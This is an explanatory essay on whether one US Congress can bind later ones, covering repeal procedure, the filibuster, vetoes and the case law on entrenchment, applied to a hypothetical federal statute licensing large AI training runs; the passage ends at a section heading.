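# Can One Congress Bind the Next? Legislative Entrenchment, Senate Procedure and the Durability of a Statutory Limit on AI

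## How a federal statute is made, changed and repealed

A federal statute is a law that both chambers of the United States Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, have passed and the President has signed. If the President vetoes it, the chambers can still enact it by a two-thirds vote in each. Unless its text sets an end date, a statute stays in force until Congress passes another statute that changes or repeals it. Many have stayed in force for decades, even though American constitutional law does not let one Congress stop a later one from repealing its work. Legislative entrenchment means making a law harder to repeal than it was to pass, or impossible to repeal. The anti-entrenchment rule is the principle that one Congress cannot bind the legislative power of a later one.

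This now matters in practice for AI policy, because AI restraint, meaning a legal limit on developing or deploying advanced AI, is worth much less if the next President can drop it. Such a limit might be a licence requirement or a power to stop a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). A hypothetical act, called the example statute here, would prohibit anyone from training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation without a federal licence. It would set up an office to issue the licences but give that office no permanent budget, so Congress would have to vote its money every year.

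### A repeal is another statute

If a new majority in Congress wants to repeal the example statute a few years later, it has to pass a repeal bill, and the Constitution requires the same steps for that bill as for the original. The clearest authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had agreed to let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his student visa. The law at the time allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a decision by its own vote, and the House did. The Court struck down that power. Repeal, the majority wrote, "no less than enactment, must conform with Art. I", the part of the Constitution that requires passage by both chambers and presentation to the President. So the House alone could not revoke a licence granted by the licensing office, even if most of its members opposed it. In 1998 the Court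 applied the same rule to the President, striking down a law that had let him cancel individual spending items after he had signed them.

Only a member of Congress can introduce the repeal bill. In the House, the Speaker sends it to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). If the committee approves the bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether it reaches the floor. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, normally sets how long members may debate and which amendments they may offer. The bill then needs a simple majority to pass, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. A united House majority can complete these steps fairly quickly.

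### The Senate

The Senate is slower because its rules don't let a simple majority end debate on most bills. Senators can therefore filibuster a bill, which means blocking a vote on it by refusing to let debate end. They no longer need to talk for hours. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) explains that a minority can stop a bill just by voting against ending debate.

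The Senate ends debate on a bill through a vote called cloture, which for most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators. Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, the Senate normally votes on it two days of session later, and if it succeeds, the bill gets at most 30 more hours of consideration. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. A repeal bill with 55 firm supporters, enough to pass it, might therefore never reach a final vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* points out that opponents can usually filibuster twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself. The threat of a filibuster is often enough, because the majority leader may leave the bill off the schedule, or its sponsors may accept changes they dislike, to avoid one.

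The Senate set the figure at 60 in a rule it wrote under its power to govern its own proceedings. The Constitution does not require that number. In December 2026, Greene found Democratic senators divided over whether to change the rule.

Two procedures avoid the need for cloture. One is unanimous consent, which passes a measure at once unless a senator objects. The Senate handles much uncontroversial business this way, but a single senator who supported the example statute could block a repeal by unanimous consent.

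Reconciliation is a budget procedure, created in 1974, that lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by simple majority. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The resulting bill gets at most 20 hours of Senate debate, so it can reach a vote without cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), Congress has made 24 laws this way since 1980, including the big tax laws of 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025. Senate rules keep out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a bare repeal of a licence requirement would probably not qualify.

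### The President and the electoral calendar

Both chambers have to agree on identical text before a bill can go to the President. One chamber may accept the other's version, or they may trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to negotiate. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the President does neither, the bill normally becomes law. A vetoed bill dies unless two-thirds of those voting in each chamber override the veto.

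Congress rarely overrides a veto. By 2019, Presidents had vetoed 2,576 bills since 1789 and Congress had overridden 111 of those vetoes, or 4.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*. That rate somewhat understates how often Congress overrides the vetoes it can vote on, because the total includes pocket vetoes, in which the President leaves a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned and Congress has no chance to override.

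Wide support for a bill before a veto is a poor guide to the vote after it. In December 2025 President Trump vetoed two bills that both chambers had passed unanimously, one giving the Miccosukee Tribe more control over part of the Florida Everglades and the other funding a water pipeline in Colorado. CBS News' *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously* reports that the House tried to override both vetoes in January and failed. The pipeline vote was 248 to 177, short of the 284 needed for a two-thirds majority. The Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 9* (2026) lists 213 Democrats and 35 Republicans in favour and 177 Republicans against. These were small local bills, and party loyalty would presumably be at least as strong on a law that the President cared about more.

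So the votes a repeal needs depend heavily on who is President. In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, the largest majority either party has had there since 2009, and, by an NBC News estimate, 259 House seats. They still cannot repeal an ordinary regulatory statute without Republican votes. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates that they need four Republican senators to reach cloture. To override a Republican President's veto, they need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members, if everyone votes. Through reconciliation they could pass a bill without the four senators needed for cloture, but the bill would still go to the President, and Presidents have vetoed four of the 29 reconciliation bills that Congress has considered. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that under these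 conditions reconciliation was more likely to be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool."

Elections add further delay. Every House seat is up for election every two years. Senators serve staggered six-year terms, so only about a third of them face the voters each time. If the public turned sharply against the example statute, one election could replace the House majority, but it would take three to put every Senate seat to a vote. Presidential elections come every four years. A repeal bill also expires at the end of each two-year Congress, so its supporters need the House, the Senate and, unless they can override a veto, the President on their side within the same two years.

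### Statutes and executive orders

An executive order has much less protection than a statute. It is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch, based on powers the Constitution or existing statutes give the office. The next President holds the same powers and can revoke the order with a signature.

The main federal measure on advanced AI was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to report to the government on their work. President Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025, without committee consideration or the possibility of a Senate filibuster.

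Members of Congress had expected this. The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that studied and tested AI models, had grown out of Biden's order, which Trump's campaign platform promised to repeal. In the last weeks of 2024, Republicans and Democrats in both chambers tried to put the institute into statute. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* described one possible route, the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats, and the technology industry had signalled its support, but Congress adjourned without passing such a law. The institute remained after the order was repealed, but the new administration was free to reshape it, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

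The episode is fair evidence of how easily an order can be undone, but weaker evidence of how well a statute would have held up, because a law that kept the institute in existence could still have left its budget and priorities open to change.

### Formal and de facto entrenchment

A law can be hard to repeal in two different ways. One is formal entrenchment, which is a legal bar to repeal. The example statute might contain a clause allowing Congress to repeal it only by a two-thirds vote of each chamber, or not for twenty years. The anti-entrenchment rule applies to such clauses, so a later Congress could repeal the clause and the rest of the statute by an ordinary bill.

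De facto entrenchment is the durability a statute gets from the ordinary difficulty of passing a repeal, without any bar on repealing it. Each veto point, meaning any person or body whose refusal stops a bill from becoming law, gives the statute's defenders another chance to block repeal. Forty-one senators can do so, as can a President backed by a third of one chamber, so the defenders don't need a majority in the country or even in Congress. The original bill had to get past the same veto points to become law.

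The framers of the Constitution argued about how hard it should be to repeal a law. According to Teaching American History's *Wednesday August 15 Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, the Pennsylvania delegate Gouverneur Morris wanted a strong barrier against "the instability of legislative assemblies" and suggested requiring three-fourths of each house to repeal a law when the President did not agree. The draft then before the delegates let two-thirds pass a law over the President's objection, so Morris was proposing formal entrenchment, which would make a law harder to repeal than to pass.

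The delegates did not adopt it, but later that day they raised the threshold for overriding any veto to three-fourths. They reconsidered in September. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina now worried that three-fourths would make it too hard to repeal bad laws that the President supported. Morris answered that many good laws "are not tried long enough to prove their merit." According to the National Park Service, the Convention went back to two-thirds by six states to four, with one divided. The compromise left passage and repeal under the same rules, so the President can veto a bill that repeals a law just as he can veto any other bill.

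### What it means for a statute to last

People who call a statute durable may mean any of three things. They may mean only that its text survives because Congress has not repealed it or amended it into something else. The veto points protect this kind of durability, which is the easiest to measure because anyone can look up whether the words are still there.

They may instead mean that the text still covers what matters. The example statute sets its limit as a fixed amount of computation. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, they can stay under the limit and never apply for a licence. Political scientists call it policy drift when a law loses its effect because the world changes and its text does not. The difficulty of legislating then works against the statute's supporters, because an amendment to lower the limit is itself a statute, which 41 senators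 can block too.

Or they may mean that someone enforces the text. The licensing office needs staff, money, and a director willing to refuse applications. The President nominates directors of such offices, and the Senate can end debate on a nomination by simple majority, so control of the office can shift without any change in the law. The money is even less secure. A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chadha* opinion recalls James Madison's response at the Convention to the concern that laws would be hard to repeal. He thought that in doubtful cases legislators would limit how long a law ran, so that it would need renewal instead of repeal.

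The licensing office needs new funding every year, but the prohibition is permanent. If Congress does nothing, the office runs out of money. Read literally, the statute would then forbid all training above the limit, because nobody could issue a licence. A company might well train anyway and bet that no prosecutor would bring a case.

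## The view that no Congress may bind its successors

Most American constitutional lawyers treat the anti-entrenchment rule as absolute, meaning that no wording in a statute can stop a later Congress from repealing it. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran 2018) names fourteen legal scholars who consider legislative entrenchment unwise, uncommon and unconstitutional, and two who prominently disagree. One of the fourteen, Charles Black, wrote in 1972 that the principle was "so obvious as rarely to be stated."

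Judges seem to have felt the same way, because they have seldom explained the rule. Eule (1987), in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, complained that the few Supreme Court decisions invoking it contained no real analysis of it. The decisions agree with one another, though in several the Court didn't need the rule to reach its result.

### The rule in the courts

The idea came from England. In his *Commentaries* of 1765, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." He reasoned that Parliament was sovereign and so had no superior, but an earlier Parliament that could bind the present one would be its superior. Parliament behaved accordingly. Eule gives the example of the 1800 act that joined Ireland to Great Britain, which also declared the two countries' established churches united for ever. Parliament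 separated them in 1869.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Georgia's legislature, many of whose members had taken bribes, had sold a vast tract of western land to speculators, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature" and thought nobody could dispute this for general laws. But he ruled against the later legislature because the land had already passed to buyers and the Constitution's Contract Clause forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. One of the founding American statements of the rule was therefore an aside, not the basis for the decision.

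*Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) comes closer to a direct ruling. In 1846 the Ohio legislature created Mahoning County and provided that its seat would be "permanently established" at the town of Canfield once the townspeople had posted a $5,000 bond and donated a plot for public buildings. They did both and built a courthouse that cost more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature voted to move the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters agreed, and they did. Canfield residents, represented by the future President James Garfield, argued that Ohio had broken a contract.

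The Court rejected the claim on two grounds. First, the location of a county seat was a public matter, and no law on such a matter could be irrepealable. Each legislature had the same power to repeal as its predecessor had to enact, "neither more nor less." Second, Ohio had kept its promise, which was to establish the seat at Canfield with the intention that it should remain, but not to keep it there. Either ground was enough to decide the case, so a lawyer can fairly call the first one a holding. But the case concerned a state legislature, and the contract claim rested on a clause of the Constitution that applies only to states.

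*Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932) concerned an act of Congress itself. In the 1890s, Congress had acquired the land for Rock Creek Park in Washington under an act that "perpetually dedicated" it as a public park and charged neighbouring owners for the benefit to their property. When a later Congress ordered a fire station built in the park, the neighbours sued, arguing that they had paid for a park in perpetuity. The Court ruled against them. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the will of a particular Congress "does not impose itself upon those to follow ..." But he used that principle to interpret the original act, which he read as a declaration of policy, not an attempt by Congress to give up its power to change its mind. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether such an attempt would have succeeded.

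In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), a case about failing savings institutions, Justice David Souter traced the rule from Blackstone through Marshall. But he added that in America it "has always lived in some tension" with the ability of legislatures to limit their successors in certain circumstances, above all by making contracts. Only three other Justices joined that part of the opinion. The savings institutions had asked for damages, not for the Court to hold Congress to the old law, so Souter's account of the rule was another aside.

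*Lockhart v. United States* (2005) raised the question of how far an earlier Congress can control the wording of later laws. The government wanted to collect an old student loan by withholding part of a man's Social Security benefits. The Social Security Act generally protects benefits from creditors and lets other laws modify this protection only "by express reference." The Supreme Court let the government collect because a 1996 law had expressly mentioned the protection and set it aside. The Court therefore said it "need not decide" what effect such a clause would have on a law that failed to mention it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, would have decided that question. He thought that if the plain meaning of a later law conflicts with an earlier one, the later law governs, whatever the earlier law required for overriding it.

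Seven years later, that question did affect the outcome of a case. In 2010 Congress reduced the mandatory sentences for crack cocaine offences. Edward Dorsey had sold 5.5 grams in 2008, and a judge sentenced him in September 2010, a month after the new law took effect. The old law required a ten-year sentence because Dorsey had an earlier drug conviction, while the new law set no minimum for that amount. But a federal statute of 1871 preserves penalties already incurred under a repealed law "unless the repealing Act shall so expressly provide," and the 2010 act contained no such express provision.

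In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), five Justices gave Dorsey the benefit of the 2010 act. The first of their six reasons was that "statutes enacted by one Congress cannot bind a later Congress," so Congress in 2010 could depart from the 1871 statute by implication. The four dissenters, led by Scalia, found no such implication in the 2010 act, but they agreed that a requirement of express repeal was ineffective. The case is the best federal authority for the rule because all nine Justices accepted it and the majority could hardly have ruled for Dorsey without it.

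None of these cases involved a federal statute that flatly forbade its own repeal, and Doran reports that scholars have struggled to find one. Eule cited only two examples of attempted entrenchment, the county seat at Canfield and a committee investigation that one Congress had authorised to continue until the end of the next. A court reviewing an anti-repeal clause would have no precedent exactly on point, but two centuries of opinions agree on the answer.

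### The arguments for the rule

One argument is that Article I of the Constitution gives every Congress the same legislative power. If the Congress of 2027 could bar repeal of the example statute until 2040, it would take away some of the power that the Constitution gives to the Congress of 2031, a body of equal rank.

This is Blackstone's argument with Article I's grant of legislative power in place of parliamentary sovereignty, and the fit is imperfect. Blackstone reasoned that nothing stood above Parliament, but the Constitution stands above Congress, and Eule found it startling that American writers kept quoting him. Even in England, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out, logic did not settle whether an all-powerful legislature keeps its full power at every moment or can permanently limit itself. Israel took the second view. In 1969 its Supreme Court refused to uphold an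 act of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, because the Knesset had passed it without following a procedure set by an earlier Knesset. The Article I argument therefore depends on reading the grant as one that no Congress can shrink for the next. That seems the natural reading, since the Constitution nowhere lets Congress shrink it, but it is not explicit in the text.

Another argument is that an unrepealable law would bypass the process for amending the Constitution. Article V requires two-thirds of both chambers, or a convention called at the request of two-thirds of the states, to propose an amendment, and three-fourths of the states to ratify it. The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport made this argument in 1995, and Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* quotes their example of a Senate rule that prohibits tax increases. If senators could not undo the rule,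 it would have the same effect as a constitutional ban on tax increases, yet no state would have ratified it.

The comparison is a little too strong. An unrepealable statute would still rank below the Constitution, so courts could strike it down like any other law, for example for violating free speech. But it would withdraw a question from the majority, which is the one thing that makes a constitution different from other law. The Convention of 1787 did not adopt Gouverneur Morris's scheme for making repeal harder, and it is hard to believe that the delegates meant to let any Congress adopt it by simple majority.

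McGinnis and Rappaport accept rules that require more than a majority to pass some bills, as long as a simple majority can change those rules. Point of Order says it is unclear how much that condition matters when opponents can block a vote on changing the rule, which is the issue in the dispute over the Senate's own procedures.

Eule's own argument begins with elections. On this view, the people hold the power to govern and lend it to their representatives, much as a client lends authority to an agent. That authority is limited in time as well as in subject, so a Congress whose term is over cannot decide what the next one may do, just as an estate agent whose contract ran out in June cannot sell the house in July. For the same reason, according to Eule, a legislature should not retroactively undo what its predecessor did, because the voters gave it no authority over that period either.

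This theory explains why the Constitution can bind Congress when a statute can't, which the Article I argument takes for granted. The people ratified the Constitution through conventions they elected for the purpose. Noah Webster, the dictionary-maker, objected at the time that conventions were commonly made up of the same men as legislatures and were "neither wiser nor better." Eule quotes him and concedes that there is something mythical about the idea that the Constitution is the voice of the people, but he thinks the assumption can be saved and leaves its defence for later.

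Defenders of the theory also have to explain why statutes outlive the Congresses that pass them. Courts still enforce the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, although everyone who voted for it died long ago. Thomas Hobbes, whom Eule cites, argued in the seventeenth century that an old law holds because the present ruler could repeal it and has let it stand. That explanation fits less well when 59 senators may want a repeal and never get a vote on it. The Senate poses a further problem because about two-thirds of its members carry over from one Congress to the next, so their mandates overlap. But Eule's argument is most convincing against long restrictions. A clause passed in 2027 and meant to last until 2040 would run well past the current term of every senator who voted for it, and past six House elections.

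There is also a practical case for the rule. In *Newton*, the Supreme Court called it "vital to the public welfare" that each legislature be able to do what present circumstances require. This seems true of a limit on AI training, since a threshold that seemed sensible in 2027 might be far too loose or far too strict by 2031. A ban on repeal may also just force people to change course in a worse way. Eule recalls the biblical Book of Esther, in which the king of Persia could not revoke his order to kill the Jews of his kingdom, so he issued a second order that let them arm themselves and strike first, and more than 75,000 people died.

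Doran thinks the debate over principle hardly matters, because an American Congress could not enforce a ban on repeal. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules of proceeding. If an old statute required a two-thirds vote of the House to repeal it, and 218 members voted for repeal, the House would declare the bill passed. The old requirement would bind later members only as long as they chose to follow it. This seems right about what happens inside Congress. Once the President has signed the repeal, though, a court may still have to choose between two contradictory statutes, and it would need a legal rule for deciding which one prevails.

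Under the last-in-time rule, if two statutes contradict each other and no reasonable interpretation can reconcile them, courts apply the later one. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule 2002) describes this as another form of the anti-entrenchment rule and argues for discarding both.

### When a later Congress has to pay

The rule protects the power to change the law, but the government sometimes has to pay damages when it does so, as the facts of *Winstar* show.

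In the early 1980s some 435 American savings and loan institutions, known as thrifts, failed. They had lent money for houses at low fixed rates and now had to pay depositors more than the old loans brought in. A federal agency insured the deposits, but by 1985 its reserves had fallen to $4.55 billion, while regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion. Regulators therefore encouraged healthier firms and outside investors to take over the failing thrifts, and often offered them favourable accounting instead of cash. Suppose a thrift owed $50 million more than its assets were worth. A buyer who took on its debts could record the $50 million gap as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the capital reserves that the law required thrifts to hold.

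In 1989 Congress ended the practice, and thrifts that had been sound on paper no longer had enough capital. Three of them sued. Regulators had seized and liquidated two, and the third had survived only by raising private capital. The Supreme Court ruled for the thrifts, seven to two. The new law was valid and applied to them as it did to everyone else, but the government had broken its contracts and owed them damages.

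The government had argued that this would let a banking regulator bind Congress. It relied on the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts will not read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Souter and the three Justices who joined him replied that the contracts surrendered no such power, because the regulators had promised only to bear the loss if the law changed. A person can make that kind of promise about things outside his control. Souter used an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow takes the risk that it won't.

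Under this reasoning, the doctrine still applies to some claims for money. If the government promises a company a tax exemption and later taxes it anyway, an order to refund the tax has the same effect as an order not to collect it, so the promise must be unmistakable. But if the government orders food for the army and then cancels, paying damages leaves all its sovereign powers intact. Souter thought the thrifts' contracts were like the food order, because enforcing them would not block any sovereign power.

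Scalia and two others reached the same result for different reasons. Scalia observed that virtually every contract about future conduct operates as a promise to pay if one fails to perform, so Souter's distinction would set few contracts apart. He would have applied the doctrine and found that the government's promise was clear enough to satisfy it. A solid majority therefore favored paying the thrifts, but no single explanation of when unmistakable terms are necessary won a majority.

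A contract is one source of a vested right, which someone already holds and the legislature cannot simply cancel. The land titles in *Fletcher* were another. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934) the Court held that Congress could not save money by repudiating the life insurance policies it had issued to soldiers in the First World War. Souter called the extent of Congress's power to create such rights against its successors "somewhat obscure," and acknowledged that compensation can discourage needed regulation by making it more expensive. In the thrifts' case, the Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998) concluded that the money should come from a fund set up to take over the insolvent insurer's obligations.

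The government can owe money under a statute alone, without a contract. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, provided that for three years the government "shall pay" part of insurers' losses in the new insurance markets. The losses were much larger than expected. Congress then used its annual spending laws to bar the health department from making the payments from its main accounts. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the government still owed the insurers about $12 billion. Congress had cut off one source of the money without repealing the obligation to pay it. The decision would not have stopped Congress from expressly repealing the programme for years that had not yet begun.

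These cases would probably be of little help to someone drafting the example statute. Compensation goes to people who lose money when a law changes, and AI developers would mostly gain if Congress repealed a limit on training. A company that had agreed to close a data centre in return for federal payments until 2040 could sue if Congress stopped paying, but not to keep the limit in force for its competitors. The public, for whose safety Congress passed the limit, would have no contract to sue on.

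### Asking a later Congress to speak clearly

Congress can also try to control how courts read future laws. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the basic procedures that federal agencies must follow, provides that no later statute modifies the act unless it does so expressly. Congress remains free to repeal any part of the act, as long as it says so.

In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), the Supreme Court had to decide what "expressly" meant. Carlos Marcello, who was fighting deportation, argued that his hearing had violated the Administrative Procedure Act because the officer who conducted it was supervised by officials trying to deport him. The immigration law of 1952 set out its own hearing procedure in detail but did not state that it displaced the older act. The Court held that the 1952 law displaced it anyway. Congress did not have to use "magical passwords" to exempt a later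 statute, and a complete procedure that differed from the older act's was express enough.

After *Marcello*, one could still argue that Congress had to meet the older act's condition, even if the Court had made it easy to meet. *Dorsey* left little basis for that argument. The majority said a later Congress may repeal the earlier clause, exempt a new law from it, or apply it in modified form, "either expressly or by implication as it chooses." Judges therefore treat the demand for express words as a background assumption when a new law is unclear, and look for what the majority called the new law's "plain import" or "fair implication."

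The Justices in *Dorsey* disagreed about how clear the implication had to be, and Scalia would have required a direct conflict between the two laws, so a clause calling for express repeal may still decide a close case. But judges already presume that Congress does not repeal its laws by accident, so the clause adds only a little to the protection every statute has.

A Congress can also set a default that applies unless a later Congress acts. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped part of federal spending for ten years and required automatic cuts if Congress exceeded the caps. It did not forbid later Congresses to change the caps, and Doran records that each of the next three relaxed them for two years at a time, in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Each had to pass a law to do so, which took more effort than ignoring a resolution would have, but that effort does not seem to have been prohibitive.

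### Treaties

The Supreme Court has concluded that Congress can override a treaty in American courts, just as it can override one of its own earlier laws, even though the President can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Constitution gives treaties and federal statutes the same status, as part of the supreme law of the land.

In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipping companies challenged a tax of fifty cents on each foreign passenger they landed, arguing that it violated treaties with friendly nations. The Supreme Court saw no conflict, but held that the statute would prevail over the earlier treaties if there were one. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), merchants claimed that a treaty entitled their sugar from the Dominican Republic to enter duty-free, as Hawaiian sugar did. The Court answered that when a statute and a treaty conflict, the later one controls,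 provided that courts can apply the treaty without further legislation. A year later it let Congress exclude a Chinese labourer whom earlier treaties had protected. Posner and Vermeule quote that case for the principle that "the last expression of the sovereign will must control."

If the United States joined a treaty limiting AI training, with the consent of 67 senators, a later Congress could authorise training above the limit by ordinary statute. Judges would try to read the statute consistently with the treaty, but if they couldn't, they would apply the statute. The United States would then be in breach of international law, and the other parties could protest, retaliate or leave the treaty. That might well make Congress hesitate, but the breach would not entitle anyone to an American court order stopping the training.

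### A clause against repeal before 2040

Suppose Congress passes the example statute in 2027 and includes the sentence "This Act may not be repealed before 2040." Eule would classify this as transitory entrenchment, an attempt to prevent change for a fixed period. The oldest example in his notes is the Athenian lawgiver Solon, who ordered that his constitution stay unaltered for a hundred years. Eule thought a temporary ban on repeal was legally no different from a permanent one, because a legislature either had the power to entrench in every form or did not have it at all.

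In 2031 a new Congress passes a one-sentence bill repealing the act, and the President signs it. Getting the question before a judge would be hard. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute anyone under a law the President has just helped to repeal, and a private group that opposed the repeal would have to show a concrete injury of its own. Perhaps a company that had invested heavily in complying with the licence rules could do so.

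A judge who reached the merits would find two statutes in direct conflict and apply the later one. The judge could do this without declaring the 2040 clause unconstitutional, by treating it as a valid part of the 2027 act that Congress had repealed along with the rest. The judge might even follow *Reichelderfer* and read the clause as a statement of policy by a Congress that knew it could not bind its successors.

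Cleverer drafting would not help. The drafters might worry that a later Congress would first repeal the 2040 clause and then the act, so they might add that nobody may repeal the clause before 2040 either. Posner and Vermeule show that this addition logically rules out the two-step repeal. Under present law, however, the later Congress does not need to repeal the clause first, because its repeal of the act would override both provisions.

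The company would also fail if it asked for money. A statute is a contract only if the legislature clearly meant to make one. The Court found no contract in the words "permanently established" or "perpetually dedicated," even though the people of Canfield had paid for a courthouse and the park's neighbours had paid for the park. A company that had only obeyed the law would have a weaker claim than the townspeople or the neighbours.

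The 2040 clause could matter slightly if the later law were less direct. In 2031, for example, Congress might leave the act alone but order the Department of Energy to train a very large model by the end of 2032, without mentioning licences. A court would first try to give effect to both laws by having the department apply for a licence. The clause would be one more reason to read them that way, though the usual presumption against implied repeal would probably be enough. If Congress had meanwhile stopped funding the licensing office, so that nobody could issue the licence, the two laws would conflict and the order to train the model would prevail.

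Repeal would not necessarily excuse earlier violations. A company that trained an unlicensed model in 2030 could still face penalties after the repeal in 2031. The 1871 statute at issue in Dorsey's case preserves those penalties unless the repealing act provides otherwise, expressly or by fair implication.

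## The view that Congress should be able to bind its successors

In 2002 Posner and Vermeule, then both law professors at the University of Chicago, argued that the anti-entrenchment rule has no good justification and that American law should drop it. They thought that if Congress has the power to pass a law, it should also be able to protect that law from repeal. Their running example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and allows only a two-thirds majority to lift the ban or change the two-thirds requirement.

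Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied to Posner and Vermeule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, arguing that the text of the Constitution supports the rule against entrenchment and that abandoning the rule would be dangerous. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objected that Posner and Vermeule had not said whether courts should enforce an entrenched law, and that their argument failed without an answer.

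### Text and history

Defenders of the rule usually infer from Article I that every Congress must have equal power. Posner and Vermeule find no such requirement in the text, and they add that equality would not rule out entrenchment, because every Congress could have the same power to bind its successors. The nineteenth-century judge Thomas Cooley feared that legislatures with this power would close one subject after another to later legislation until none was left. Posner and Vermeule think Cooley overlooked how often new technology creates new subjects. A Congress of the 1980s could hardly have closed off the regulation of large AI models, which did not yet exist.

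Posner and Vermeule also point to sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date. Everyone accepts these, although a sunset clause prevents a later Congress from keeping a law by doing nothing, much as an entrenching clause prevents it from removing a law by repeal. But a later majority can pass an expiring law again, while it cannot repeal an entrenched one. Posner and Vermeule would call this objection circular, since it assumes that the later majority is entitled to change the law. That is fair as a point of logic, but an entrenching clause still restricts a later majority more than a sunset clause does.

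Their historical evidence is thin. In *The Federalist*, Alexander Hamilton called the preference for later statutes over earlier ones a "mere rule of construction," which they take to mean a guide for reading laws that are silent on the matter. They also cite a 1790 letter in which James Madison divided political acts into constitutions, ordinary laws, and laws that the legislature cannot revoke at will. But Madison said the irrevocable laws involved "stipulations," so he probably meant contracts such as the public debt. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, cite other early comments by Madison as evidence that the framers adopted the English practice against entrenchment.

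Posner and Vermeule read that English practice differently. They count Parliament's union with Ireland as a successful entrenchment because its terms lasted longer than many constitutions have. The promise of a united church held for 69 years, but it is hard to know how much the wording contributed to that.

Roberts and Chemerinsky sought a stronger argument in the clause that lets each chamber determine the rules of its proceedings. In their view, it guarantees every Congress full control over how it passes laws, so an earlier Congress cannot impose a two-thirds vote on a later one. Doran finds this circular too. Either the House of 2027 lacks full control over its rules because it can't bind the House of 2031, or the House of 2031 lacks full control because it is bound. The clause doesn't specify whose control takes priority. Chemerinsky had earlier written, with Catherine Fisk, that it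 "is silent as to timing." Doran's own argument from the clause avoids this problem because it concerns only what a later House or Senate can do in practice.

So Roberts and Chemerinsky's textual reply doesn't prove their case. But Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants, and Posner and Vermeule have to show that the power to entrench is one of them. They rely mainly on Congress's power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, which courts have long read to cover laws that are merely useful. Their argument is respectable but not conclusive. When the text doesn't settle a question, lawyers normally turn to the courts, and the Supreme Court has consistently accepted the rule against entrenchment.

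### How Congress already binds the future

Posner and Vermeule are more persuasive when they describe what Congress already does. Suppose that instead of banning bicycles, Congress replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority wants cyclists back but won't spend the money to repave. The gravel keeps bicycles out as effectively as a two-thirds clause would. They argue that if Congress may lay the gravel, it should also be allowed to pass the clause.

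Much of what governments do resembles the gravel. Congress borrows money that later taxpayers must repay. It can sell public land, or close a department and lose expertise that took decades to build. The Senate can confirm a 45-year-old judge who is still deciding cases 35 years later. Posner and Vermeule also mention the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which in their view protects a policy of low inflation because politicians who interfere with it suffer serious political damage. Judges also bind the future, because later courts treat their decisions as authority.

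Roberts and Chemerinsky, like Sterk, regard all this as different in kind from a legal bar on repeal. Michael Klarman, another critic of entrenchment, argued in 1997 that a majority can't avoid affecting the future when it governs in its own time, whereas entrenching a law is an unnecessary attempt to control the future.

This reply mostly succeeds. A later majority that dislikes the gravel can decide whether bicycles are worth the cost of new paths. With the two-thirds clause, 66 senators might all want bicycles back and be unable to get them, however much they were willing to spend, unless they won one more vote. Gravel also costs money, which limits how much of it any Congress will lay. An entrenching clause takes only a sentence to write, so a majority that could use such clauses might attach one to nearly everything it passed.

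The argument still shows that no majority has ever started with a blank slate, so the anti-entrenchment rule cannot rest on a right to one. This matters for AI because leaving it unregulated can also have irreversible effects. If Congress permits a company to train a dangerous model and the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, no later Congress can recall them.

### Promises that outlast a majority

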